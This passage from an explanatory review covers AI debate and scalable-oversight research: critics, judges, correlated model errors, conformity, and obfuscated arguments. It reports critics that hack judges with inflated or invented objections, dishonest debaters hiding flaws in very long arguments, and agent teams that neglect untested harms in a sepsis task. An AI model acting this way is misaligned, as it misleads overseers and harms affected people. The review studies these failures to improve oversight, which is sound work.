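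Rebuttals produced gains here, but Elasky and colleagues found that they add little for weak judges. This may be because the critic in their study could agree with the proposer, while Arcadia Alignment forbade its critic to concede, leaving more false objections for the rebuttal to correct.

The extra rounds also added text, so the researchers ran a control in which Sonnet 4.6 had no opponent but could think for as many tokens as the longest debate. Debate still did better on LiveCodeBench and the grid puzzles, but the extra thinking did better on Lean, so the critic's gain there may come from the additional tokens. However, the control matched only the length of one debate, not the compute used for the whole tree. Even the condition with an ordinary, unselected critic averaged its score over the sampled criticisms of each solution. A user who samples only one criticism would get a noisier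 score and probably a smaller benefit.

### Searching for harsher criticism

If selection by worst score worked as intended, the harshest of ten criticisms should expose more errors than an ordinary one. Arcadia Alignment found no measurable gain in accuracy from searching for harsher criticisms or stronger rebuttals, but the study used so few questions that it could have missed a small gain or loss.

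A follow-up comment on the study compared two ways of using the same extra criticisms. Averaging the judge's scores over them helped much more than keeping only the most damaging criticism, which helped little except on LiveCodeBench with rebuttals. This fits the example above, in which a persuasive false objection affected the average less.

Harsher criticism helped on five of the ten programming questions, because the stronger critics worked out numerical cases in which the program failed. It hurt on another question, where even the strongest critic couldn't find a failing case.

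One of the five shows what the search rewards. The task concerns a tree with *a* arms of *b* points each. A walker starts at the centre and moves to a random neighbouring point at each step, and the program must calculate the average number of steps needed to visit every point. The proposer's program used the formula

a × b × (a × b + a − 1)

which it had guessed because it gives the right answer, 20, for the one example supplied, with two arms of two points. A weak criticism tried several small cases and wrongly concluded that the formula fitted all of them. The judge still gave the program a score of 0.59. A strong criticism considered two arms of one point each, where the formula gives 6, and asserted that the true average is 4. The judge's score fell to zero.

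The formula does fail in that case, but the strong criticism's arithmetic is also wrong. The walker needs one step to reach either end point and then four more on average to reach the other, so the true average is 5. The judge reached the right verdict by accepting a wrong calculation. The search had selected this criticism for its effect on the judge, and an equally confident error might have led the judge to reject a correct program.

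### Why critics that think aloud lose the judge's trust

To save money, the researchers switched off Sonnet 4.6's hidden reasoning, so the critic had to start listing flaws before it had worked out whether any existed. It often claimed a flaw, checked it, found nothing wrong and moved on to another. By the time it reached a real error, the judge had seen several false claims and had good reason to doubt the next one. The critic followed this pattern in its weak criticism of the tree program, repeatedly calling the formula's success accidental.

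A critic with a private draft could test those cases first and present only one that fails. Arcadia Alignment's results may therefore understate what a good critic can do. But a private draft also hides evidence from the judge. If a critic fails to find a fault nine times and then invents one, the judge sees only the invented fault.

The judge also couldn't reason before answering, because it answered in one word. When the researchers let it reason on the programming questions, accuracy without an opponent rose, but their conclusions about the critic and rebuttal held. The general pattern also held on 30 questions drawn at random from those that Sonnet 4.6 sometimes got right. The researchers didn't test how much the results depend on the debaters' prompts.

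### Judge hacking under stronger pressure

Best-of-10 puts less pressure on a judge than training does, because training can reinforce a trick that works across thousands of questions. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of training pressure in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics, using rewards from a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They used the correct answers only to measure the results.

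Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between that result and the peak without a critic. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without correct answers couldn't tell when to stop training, just as a user without them can't tell when N is too large.

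The critic could hack the judge too. In early runs, its criticisms kept getting longer until it won almost every debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report that accuracy collapsed in such runs. Even in the successful runs, the critic wrote in bold and capital letters and insisted that solutions contained a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". The two attribute the critic's advantage to going second, which lets it tailor its attack to a solution that is already written.

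Limiting criticisms to 150 words kept the game balanced but risked cutting off objections that need more space. The same limit would be a simple precaution at inference, where keeping the harshest of many criticisms also favours those that sway the judge, whether or not they are valid.

### Comparing answers in pairs

Scoring answers one at a time works poorly when several get the same score. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) found that the rate of ties for the top score on the GSM-Plus maths problems rose from 56% to 93% as the pool grew from two answers to eight. A tournament avoids many of these ties by comparing answers in pairs and picking the better one.

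In one system, critics first discard answers that they judge faulty. A model then compares each remaining pair several times, and the system chooses the answer that wins the most pairings. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, GPT-5.4 nano solved 67.0% in a single attempt. When it made eight attempts, at least one was correct on 79.0% of tasks, and the system chose a correct one on 76.4%. The system had rejected a correct repair in only 11% of its failures.

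Like a majority vote, repeating a comparison strengthens whatever tendency the model has, right or wrong. Sunkaraneni and colleagues found cases where the comparing model favoured wrong answers, so using it to select was worse than not selecting at all. Giving the model better evidence helped more reliably than repeating the comparison. When it chose from a fixed set of repairs written by another model, letting it read the surrounding code raised the share of problems solved from 67.0% to 69.6%.

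### Debate tournaments in Google's Co-Scientist

A tournament can include a debate, though these comparisons did not. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that ranks research hypotheses in a tournament with debates. Several copies of Gemini, with different prompts, propose the hypotheses, review them against the literature and enter them in the tournament.

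Each new hypothesis starts with an Elo rating of 1200. The system tends to pair similar hypotheses and prioritizes new and highly rated ones. For the top-ranked hypotheses, Gemini simulates a debate between scientists over several turns, then picks a winner. It compares lower-ranked ones in a single turn. The winner gains rating points and the loser loses points. The system also writes improved versions of leading hypotheses, but enters them as new competitors so that a bad revision can't replace a good original.

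To check the ratings against known answers, Gottweis and colleagues ran the system on the science questions in GPQA-Diamond. Answers with higher ratings were right more often, and the top-rated answer was right on 78.4% of questions. They compared these results with the accuracy of individual Gemini answers to the same questions, so this doesn't show whether the tournament beats a plain vote.

They also compared the debate prompt with one that just asked which idea was better. In 2,000 ordinary matches, debate made no difference with Gemini 2.0 Flash and helped with 2.5 Flash. Among highly rated ideas, where the choice is harder, it helped with both. It nearly removed a bias towards whichever idea came second. One model writes all sides of these debates, so the benefit may come from a longer, more balanced comparison rather than from independent opposition.

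The evidence is weaker for open research questions. Across 203 research goals, the ratings of the best hypotheses rose as the system used more computation. But the system's own judge assigns those ratings, and the system feeds patterns from past reviews and debates back into the prompts that produce new hypotheses. Some of the rise could come from hypotheses that match the judge's preferences better but aren't scientifically better. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings aren't based on independent ground truth and call for more objective measures.

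Experts ranked the output of Co-Scientist and three single models on 11 research goals. Co-Scientist did best, but its average rank of 2.36 out of four was only slightly better than the midpoint of 2.5. In laboratory tests, three of five drugs that experts had selected from the system's top 30 candidates inhibited leukaemia cells. In a separate search for drugs with no earlier evidence of working against the disease, one of three did. These results show that the system can propose ideas worth testing, but not that a higher-ranked hypothesis is more likely to succeed, because experts helped to choose the drugs and the laboratory tested no low-ranked ones for comparison.

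## Errors the models share, and agreement without evidence

A group of models can settle on a wrong answer in two ways. In the train example, every model might get 2 hours 25 minutes, so none objects. Or one model might get the right answer, 2 hours 35 minutes, and abandon it after reading four messages with a different answer. A more open discussion won't do much to correct a mistake they all make. It might preserve the right answer in the second case, but so would counting the votes before the discussion.

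### How a shared mistake defeats a vote

Suppose five models are each wrong on 20% of questions. If their errors are independent, all five are wrong on 0.2⁵ of the questions, or about 0.03%. If instead 15 of those 20 percentage points come from a misconception that all five share, they are all wrong on at least 15% of questions.

The table works this out for questions with two possible answers, treating the other five points of error as independent.

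| | All errors independent | 15 points shared |
|---|---|---|
| One model is wrong | 20% | 20% |
| The majority is wrong | 5.8% | 15.2% |
| All five are wrong | 0.03% | 15.0% |
| All five agree | 33% | 78% |
| A unanimous answer is wrong | 0.1% | 19% |

When the models share the misconception, they are unanimous more than twice as often as they would be with independent errors, and nearly one in five of their unanimous answers is wrong. If their errors were independent, a user could trust a unanimous answer almost completely. A user who sees only the answers can't tell which situation applies.

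### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer to questions that both get wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random. One model from Google and one from the company Writer matched on 99.87% of their joint errors, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

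Random picking is a weak baseline, because writers of multiple-choice tests try to make some wrong options tempting. Mistakes in the answer key would also inflate the figures, since all the models that answered those questions correctly would seem to share an error.

The answer key could matter most for the best models, which make few real mistakes, so the most worrying result calls for some caution. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even after controlling for company, architecture and size. But they found the same pattern when 20 models rated how well CVs matched jobs in 1,800 pairings, a task with no answer options. For that task, they compared the models' ratings with human ratings, which are a matter of opinion.

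Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

similarity = (c − e) / (1 − e)

Here c is the chance that two models pick the same option, and e is what that chance would be if each model kept its accuracy but their errors were independent. Two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree about 65% of the time by chance (0.8 × 0.8 for right answers, plus 0.2 × 0.2 / 3 for wrong ones). If they actually agree 85% of the time, their similarity is 0.57.

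Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its band. Similarity rose with accuracy on both tests. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't explain much of the rise. The models all date from early 2025 or before, and the trend may not have continued.

Shared errors also affect judges. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). All nine judges accepted more answers from models that resembled them, even after adjusting for accuracy. A judge from a different company can therefore still approve a mistake that it would have made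 itself.

### When repeated answers drown out the question

In *Multi-LLM Debate*, Estornell and Liu (2024) studied how discussion affects mistakes that models share. Their mathematical model has the same form as Hu and colleagues', so each answer a language model reads multiplies the odds of one interpretation of the question or another.

Suppose the question itself favours the right reading by 10 to 1, and each wrong answer is 1.5 times as likely under the wrong reading. After five such answers, belief in the right reading is 57%. After six it is 47%, and after ten it is 15%. Repeated wrong answers can therefore outweigh the question even if none of them is convincing on its own.

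Estornell and Liu prove three results of this kind:

- With more and more copies of one model, the chance that another round changes the reading they find most likely falls to zero.
- With more and more similar answers in the prompt, the next answer comes to depend only on the reading behind them, and the question itself stops mattering.
- The more members of a group share a misconception, the lower the group's average accuracy at the end of the debate.

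They call this an echo chamber. The proofs assume that the question and the other answers affect what a model writes next only through its reading of the question. Copies of one mistake count as separate evidence, as in Hu and colleagues' formula, and the effect would disappear in a model that counted them once. The first two results describe very large groups, while most debates have between three and six members. These two results also apply when the majority is right, and the echo then does no harm.

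In tests on models from 2023 and 2024, a model was more likely to give an answer the more often that answer appeared among the 11 it had read. Estornell and Liu tried three remedies between rounds:

1. Diversity pruning keeps only the answers that differ most from one another.
2. Quality pruning keeps the answers closest in meaning to the question.
3. Misconception refutation has a model list the errors in each answer, rebut them and write a corrected version.

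With six copies of GPT-3.5 debating for ten rounds, the three remedies together raised accuracy from 74% to 79% on exam questions, from 63% to 69% on common misconceptions, and from 88% to 93% on arithmetic. Six copies of Mistral 7B gained at most three points and lost one on arithmetic. Some of the remedies lowered accuracy when used alone.

Each remedy has a weakness. Diversity pruning removes repeated answers whether they are right or wrong. Quality pruning favors relevant answers, which can still be wrong. Refutation takes many extra model calls, and the experiments didn't include a vote that used as much computation. A model that shares the misconception is also unlikely to list it as an error.

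### What went wrong in 100 failed debates

In *M3MAD-Bench*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) read 100 debates that had ended in a wrong answer and assigned each a cause. In 65, the models had reinforced one another's mistaken assumptions. In 17, a right answer had come up but the final step didn't select it. In the other 18, either models had given up a right answer to agree with the group, or the discussion had deteriorated into repetition or broken formatting.

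By this count, conformity accounts for at most 18% of the failures, and shared error is the larger problem. But applying the categories takes some judgement, and the models were fairly small (up to 14 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o-mini). The sample also contains only failures, so it can't be used to measure how many mistakes the debates corrected.

When models share a mistake, ordering one of them to disagree produces an objection but gives that model no new reason to think the answer is wrong. It would be made to object to a correct answer too. *M3MAD-Bench* includes a design by Liang and colleagues in which the second debater must oppose the first. Averaged over seven text tests, this design scored 1.7 to 12.9 points below a single answer across the five models tested, while ordinary group debate scored 1.0 to 2.9 points above a single answer.

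### Giving up a right answer

Conformity is easiest to see by comparing a vote on the models' first answers with a vote after discussion. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) made this comparison for ten groups of three agents, drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Two rounds of discussion lowered accuracy in 21 of 30 comparisons, including all ten on common-sense questions. The table shows accuracy before and after discussion for four of the groups.

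| Group | Common-sense questions | Exam questions (MMLU) | School maths (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

Many of the individual changes are within the margin of error, but the large ones are mostly losses. Models changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse, and were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other model in the group had given it. This could be due to social pressure, or to the fact that a model tends to be the only one with the right answer on hard questions, where it may already have been unsure.

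Wynn and colleagues also told the models that they would earn a payoff for each correct answer and nothing for agreement. The models gave up correct answers about as often as before, and in many cases more often.

These are old, small models, and newer reasoning models change far fewer of their answers. But holding a firm opinion doesn't seem to protect a model from persuasion. Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, tested seven open models with between 4 and 72 billion parameters on three tasks with two possible labels, such as deciding whether a text is sarcastic. Whenever two models disagreed, one of them read the other's label and explanation and then answered again. The researchers ran everything ten times to estimate

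influence = P(gives the other model's label after reading it) − P(gave that label before)

If a model chose "sarcastic" 10% of the time on its own and 80% of the time after reading the other model's case, it moved by 0.7. Most pairs of models had average scores above 0.5.

Models that gave more consistent answers tended to be more open to influence (a correlation of 0.61). Gemma 27B gave the same label in all ten runs on almost every sarcasm text, yet its average influence score was 0.89 when it read another model's answer. When different models from the same family were paired, small ones were often as persuasive as large ones, although the small Qwen model was not.

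Average scores varied about twice as much between receiving models as between persuading models. In 7% to 15% of cases, depending on the task, the receiving model became more committed to its own label.

The content of the explanations mattered too. When Laustsen and colleagues swapped the two sides' answers and explanations, so that each model saw its own case presented as the other's, both models still leaned towards the explanations that gpt-oss-20b had written. This fits the finding by Zhao and colleagues that models respond to the content of an argument. The influence score counts a change in either direction, so this result doesn't show that the models move towards the truth. After the exchange, accuracy mostly rose on the sarcasm task, the hardest, and generally fell on the easiest task, telling positive from negative statements.

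### Eight models review the same papers

Reviewing research papers is a harder test for a group of models because there is no list of options to choose from and papers can have many kinds of faults. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) reports on a study that Yuxiang Wei and colleagues submitted on 3 December 2026. The study covers eight models from different families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, and 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences.

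Even combined, the eight reviews omitted 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers named. When the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings. The panel of eight agreed with independent human ratings about as well as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would.

Correlated errors could explain why eight models are worth so few people. If the errors in n ratings have a correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of

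n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

ratings with independent errors. With a correlation of 0.3, eight ratings are worth 2.6 independent ones, and no number of extra models would raise that above 3.3. The study compares models with people, who also share some errors, so its figure doesn't reveal the correlation.

Wei and colleagues then had nine models decide whether to accept each paper. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they read reviews by models, and on 5.8% when they read the human reviews. In one case, all nine accepted a paper the conference had rejected, based on the models' reviews, but most rejected it after reading the human ones. Some difference is to be expected, since the conference had based its decisions on those same human reviews.

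The study measures agreement with people, who also miss things. Its main count of missed weaknesses gives the models no credit for faults that only the models noticed. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that AI reviews were better than those of well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. A panel of models could therefore write better reviews than a person and still have gaps that all its members share.

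Models don't always notice the same things, either. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), six AI reviewers rated the same 150 papers separately, and the rank correlations between their ratings ranged from 0.15 to 0.66. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) planted one serious flaw in each of 200 published articles, and four current models detected between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws. The choice of reviewer therefore matters a great deal, but the detection rates don't show whether the weaker models caught any flaws that the best one missed.

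Human reviewers also converge without becoming more reliable. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) cites an experiment in which discussion among grant reviewers increased agreement within panels but reduced it between panels. If discussion had helped each panel judge the proposals more accurately, agreement between panels should have increased too.

### Mixing model families

Kim and colleagues' figures suggest that using models from different companies, the usual advice for avoiding shared errors, removes only a small part of them. On the four-option leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, those from the same company gave the same wrong answer only about 2 percentage points more often than otherwise similar models from different companies. On the other leaderboard the difference was about 7 points, and sharing an architecture added roughly another 8.

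Debates between different models have had similarly modest results. Li and colleagues compared groups of three different models with groups of three copies of the same model, using three debate methods on text and image questions. The table gives average accuracy.

| Questions and method | Copies of the worst model | Mixed group | Copies of the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, read and revise | 63.6 | 72.9 | 72.9 |
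| Text, assigned opponent | 45.9 | 62.4 | 66.2 |
| Text, different reasoning methods | 54.1 | 66.3 | 67.0 |
| Images, read and revise | 29.3 | 61.9 | 62.6 |
| Images, assigned opponent | 27.3 | 49.6 | 46.0 |
| Images, different reasoning methods | 26.3 | 58.3 | 63.2 |

The mixed group beat the best single-model group once, tied with it once, and always did far better than the worst. Mixing therefore protects against a poor choice when a developer doesn't know which model suits a task, but a developer who does know would usually do as well or better with copies of that model.

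A weak member can also hurt a group's accuracy more than its different errors help. In Wynn and colleagues' experiments, the group with one of each model scored 63.4% on the exam questions after discussion, while GPT-4o-mini scored 82.6% alone. Estornell and Liu likewise found that in ordinary debate, a group of three copies of GPT-3.5 and three of Llama 3 did worse than six copies of GPT-3.5 on all four of their tests.

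Laustsen and colleagues found that pairs of different models classified texts more accurately than pairs of the same model. But the two kinds of pair faced different questions, because a model can disagree with its own copy only on texts where its answer varies from run to run.

Mixing models seems most promising when they are about equally good and a developer has checked that they fail on different questions. Zhao and colleagues got a small gain this way even with variants of a single model.

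### Keeping the first answers separate

If each model answers before it reads the others' answers, the software has a record of their independent answers. Voting on those answers prevents conformity entirely, and in Wynn and colleagues' experiments it beat discussion more often than not. The record also makes agreement easier to interpret, because five matching first answers are better evidence than five that matched only after two rounds of discussion.

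Having models answer separately does not correct a misconception they all share. In the example at the start of this section, the five models answered separately, and all five were still wrong on 15% of questions. Voting without discussion also loses the corrections that discussion sometimes produces.

A compromise is to let the models talk but keep each one's first answer and reasoning in its prompt. This made a large difference to Qwen 72B. Llama 70B's influence on it was 0.13 when Qwen could see its own earlier case and 0.76 when it could not. When both sides' labels were shown without explanations, the figure was 0.53. Qwen's influence on Llama 70B was 0.53 with or without Llama's own earlier case. The precaution takes little effort, but a developer would have to test whether a given model benefits.

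### Evidence from outside the discussion

Checking answers with a timetable, a calculator or a test run can reveal a mistake that all the models share, which mixing model families or voting on separate answers cannot do. In Yang and colleagues' programming comparison, running the example tests worked better than using a model as the judge.

Somebody still has to run the check and act on the result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with teams of nine, each with a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions asked it to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Catching 95% would have cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose which target to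 miss.

The teams' programs missed more sepsis cases than the single agents' programs did. The gap in detection rate was 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model tested, about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 or less with two weaker models. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

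Mutual criticism didn't reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues tried separate reviewers, programmers who reviewed one another, and review by the manager. They tested each with ordinary instructions and with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped somewhat with the two strongest models.

Averaged over the models, the single agent's program caught 24.1 percentage points more of the cases than the team's. Judging by the transcripts, this seems to be because agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real patient records and, when they did notice missed cases, less likely to try to fix them. Many treated the problem as outside their assigned part. Adjusting for whether anyone had tested the whole program reduced the gap to 18.4 points. Also adjusting for whether anyone had noticed harm reduced it to 16.8, and adding whether anyone had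 tried to fix it reduced it to 3.9.

On these figures, missing tests account for about a quarter of the gap and failure to act accounts for about half. They are correlations, and the model that labelled the transcripts had access to the outcome of each run. The same behaviours explained much less of the gap on the news task.

The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. On the sepsis task, this raised the share of cases caught by 31.8 points compared with the ordinary team. Making one agent responsible raised it by 26.4 points on its own, and writing down the requirements raised it by 15.2.

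## Arguments too long for the judge to check

Some answers rest on arguments too long for any judge to read, such as a thousand-page proof or a change to a huge program. Debate might still settle whether these answers are right, because the judge only has to check the final point of disagreement between the two sides.

### Following one line of dispute

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from code review. One model writes a large change to a program, and a second model claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model defends the function by tracing it step by step, and the second disputes one step, a call to a library of ready-made code. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company runs a different version. A judge can look up the version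 without reading the rest of the program.

Irving and colleagues picture the full justification of an answer as a tree, with a branch for every possible objection and reply. A debate follows one path through the tree. If both sides argue as well as possible, that path is evidence about the whole tree, because a critic with a better objection would have used it.

The path through the argument stays short only if a debater who changes course loses. In the holiday example, Alice would lose if she answered Bob's case for Bali by switching from Alaska to Hawaii. Similarly, a critic of a long proof has to name the first mistake. By doing so it accepts all the earlier steps, so it can't dispute them later.

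### Counting primes by halving

Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers. Suppose a proposer claims there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The proposer must split the range in half and give a count for each half. The two counts have to add up to seven, so at least one is wrong. The critic picks a half with a wrong count, and the proposer then splits that half.

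| Disputed range | Claimed primes | Proposer's split | True split | Critic picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 + 3 | 4 + 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 + 2 | 1 + 1 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 + 1 | 1 + 0 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 1 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 15 |

After four halvings, the proposer is defending the claim that 15 is prime, which the judge refutes by dividing 15 by 3. The judge's only other task is to check that each split adds up, so it never has to count the primes. If the proposer had put the extra prime somewhere else, the critic would have challenged that part instead.

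Each doubling of the range adds only one halving, so 40 halvings are enough for a range of about a trillion numbers. The critic's job is harder because it needs the true count in each half to identify which half to dispute.

### The PSPACE theorem and what it assumes

Irving and colleagues generalise this with a theorem from complexity theory, which studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size. They replace the human judge with a fast algorithm H, which reads a question q and the debaters' statements and outputs 1 if the first debater wins. The first debater can force a win if

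there is an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂ … such that H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

Here x₀, x₂ and so on are the first debater's statements, and x₁, x₃ and so on are the replies. Without debaters, H can answer only questions it can work out quickly by itself. With one debater, it can also answer questions whose solutions it can check quickly, and each further turn may extend the range.

Debate can settle every problem in the class PSPACE if the number of turns can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with memory that grows in the same way, however long it takes. One example is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves. The tree of possible games is enormous, but the judge only has to check that one game followed the rules and what its final score was.

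The theorem assumes that both debaters play optimally, which may require unlimited computation, and that the judge makes no mistakes in its own small checks. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect practical systems to play optimally. Unlike a fixed algorithm, people also tend to judge arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion.

Under the same assumption of all-powerful debaters, the judge needs to read very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), one debater writes down the result of every operation in a computation, and the other names one result that is wrong. For a million simple logical operations, the judge reads about 20 bits to learn which operation is in dispute, and three more for its two inputs and claimed result. This saves time only for the judge, since one debater still has to write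 out a million results and the other has to find the error.

### The digit experiment

In 2018, Irving and colleagues tested debate on handwritten digits, using a game so small that play came close to optimal. They trained the judge on randomly chosen pixels and then left it unchanged. Debate raised accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% when the judge saw six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% when it saw four.

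The debaters were search procedures rather than trained models. They chose each pixel by simulating 10,000 continuations of the game and using the judge to score the outcomes. Both sides could therefore compute exactly how the judge would react to any set of pixels, which no debater can do with a human judge.

Much of the improvement depended on making the liar name a false digit before the game began. When any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, accuracy with six pixels was only 74.4%. The liar's remaining wins came mostly from passing off other digits as an 8 or a 9. This was probably because the debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so the honest debater couldn't show the judge a gap where an 8 would have had a line.

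### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The prime-counting critic could always identify the wrong half, but in *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described what can happen when a critic can't. They had run debates about physics problems with people as debaters and judges, and had changed the rules to counter one dishonest tactic after another. For example, to stop debaters from changing the meaning of an earlier statement, they proposed questioning a saved copy of the model that had made it, which would have no access to the later debate.

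They had no remedy for what they call an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that its conclusion is false, but it has so many steps that neither can find the one that is wrong. They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a number of 617 digits. A quick test shows that it has smaller factors, but nobody is known to have found them. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors and offers two steps:

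1. It has no prime factor below some number X.
2. It has no prime factor above X.

The honest debater knows that at least one step is false, but it can't tell which without knowing something about where the factors are. If it guesses a step, the dishonest debater splits that step's range in two, and the honest debater faces the same problem again.

Barnes and Christiano also give a general method for defending a false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts both A and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is wrong, but finding out which requires knowing whether A is true. Splitting each statement again in a similar way gives four statements, one of them false, and ten rounds in total give 1,024. A critic choosing at random would need about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of hitting the false one.

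The critic can say only that there must be a flaw somewhere, and a bluffing critic can say the same about a long argument that is entirely correct. Checking a few steps hardly helps the judge tell these cases apart. If one step in 1,000 is false and the judge checks 20, all 20 will be sound 98% of the time. The judge will reject long, correct arguments if it takes the critic's word, and accept false, obfuscated ones if it requires the critic to point to the flaw.

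The RSA argument looks suspicious, and Barnes and Christiano didn't think it would cause trouble in practice. They were more worried about the physics debates, where they could build obfuscated arguments for every question they studied and saw no way for a judge to tell these from honest ones. In partly drawn trees of honest arguments, the two sides' probabilities for a final step were sometimes as close as 100% and 96%, so the judge often had to be at least 99% sure to favour the honest side. However, they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in the obfuscated arguments.

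*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) names the problem as the main way that debate could fail to match the result of a full check, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists it as a subject of active research.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) has the proposer write out its complete argument in steps that a person could check. The critic reads all of it and names one faulty step, and the judge checks only that step, so the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument. An honest debater needs only slightly more computation than the reasoning itself takes, even if its opponent has unlimited computation.

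The method also covers steps that people disagree about. Suppose the proposer is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out one study because of a flaw in the study's methods. The proposer must estimate what share of people would agree that the flaw is there, say 75%. If the critic disputes the estimate, a group of people judge the study, and the proposer wins if close to 75% of them agree.

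A fixed number of judgements can still be enormous. The published protocol asks for

192 × d² × log 100

judgements of the disputed step, where d is 150 times a measure of how strongly the final answer depends on small shifts in people's judgements. Even if that measure is only 1, the formula gives millions. A practical system would have to poll far fewer people and accept a weaker guarantee.

The method drops the human judge at inference. The user receives the proposer's answer unless the critic points out a flaw, so the answer's safety depends on how thoroughly the critic checks it. The proof assumes both models can predict human judgements very accurately.

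The larger limitation is the length of argument the model can write. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument a person could check may be too long for the model to produce, even when the model's own reasoning is short. Barnes and Christiano note the same difficulty in human experts, who can often be justifiably 90% sure of something without being able to write, in a reasonable time, an argument a layperson could check.

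### Letting the critic be uncertain

In prover-estimator debate, the subject of the 2025 paper, the critic does not have to find the flaw. The proposer, here called the prover, splits its claim into a few subclaims. The critic, called the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and states that its probability is too high or too low. They repeat this process on the chosen subclaim until they reach something that a judge can check. If the prover named the right direction, its reward increases with the size of the estimator's error.

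Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, and both sides know that one is false but not which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover can only pick one at random, which will probably be true, so the estimator is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point. The prover therefore gains almost nothing from a flaw that it can't find itself. An honest prover that knows its subclaims are true can still expose an estimator that doubts them without good reason.

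The cost of this rule is that an honest prover can lose if its argument is too delicate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number ρ. If each subclaim's answer changes with a probability of at most ε, then

probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

If 66 of 99 studies support a drug, at least 17 of those 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the claim that most of the studies support it, so ρ is 66/17, or about 4. If only 50 support it, a single error is enough and ρ is 50. A proof with 50 essential steps also has a ρ of 50. The protocol works well when ρ is small, but it rejects arguments with a large ρ whether or not they are true.

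Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any given prover, there is an estimator that wins on average against false arguments without using vastly more computation. The bound still allows a lot of extra computation, since it grows roughly eightfold with each extra subclaim per round. The proof builds the estimator from the true answers, which nobody has in practice, so training would have to find one some other way. An early version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected paper dates from July 2026.

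### Checking a random part

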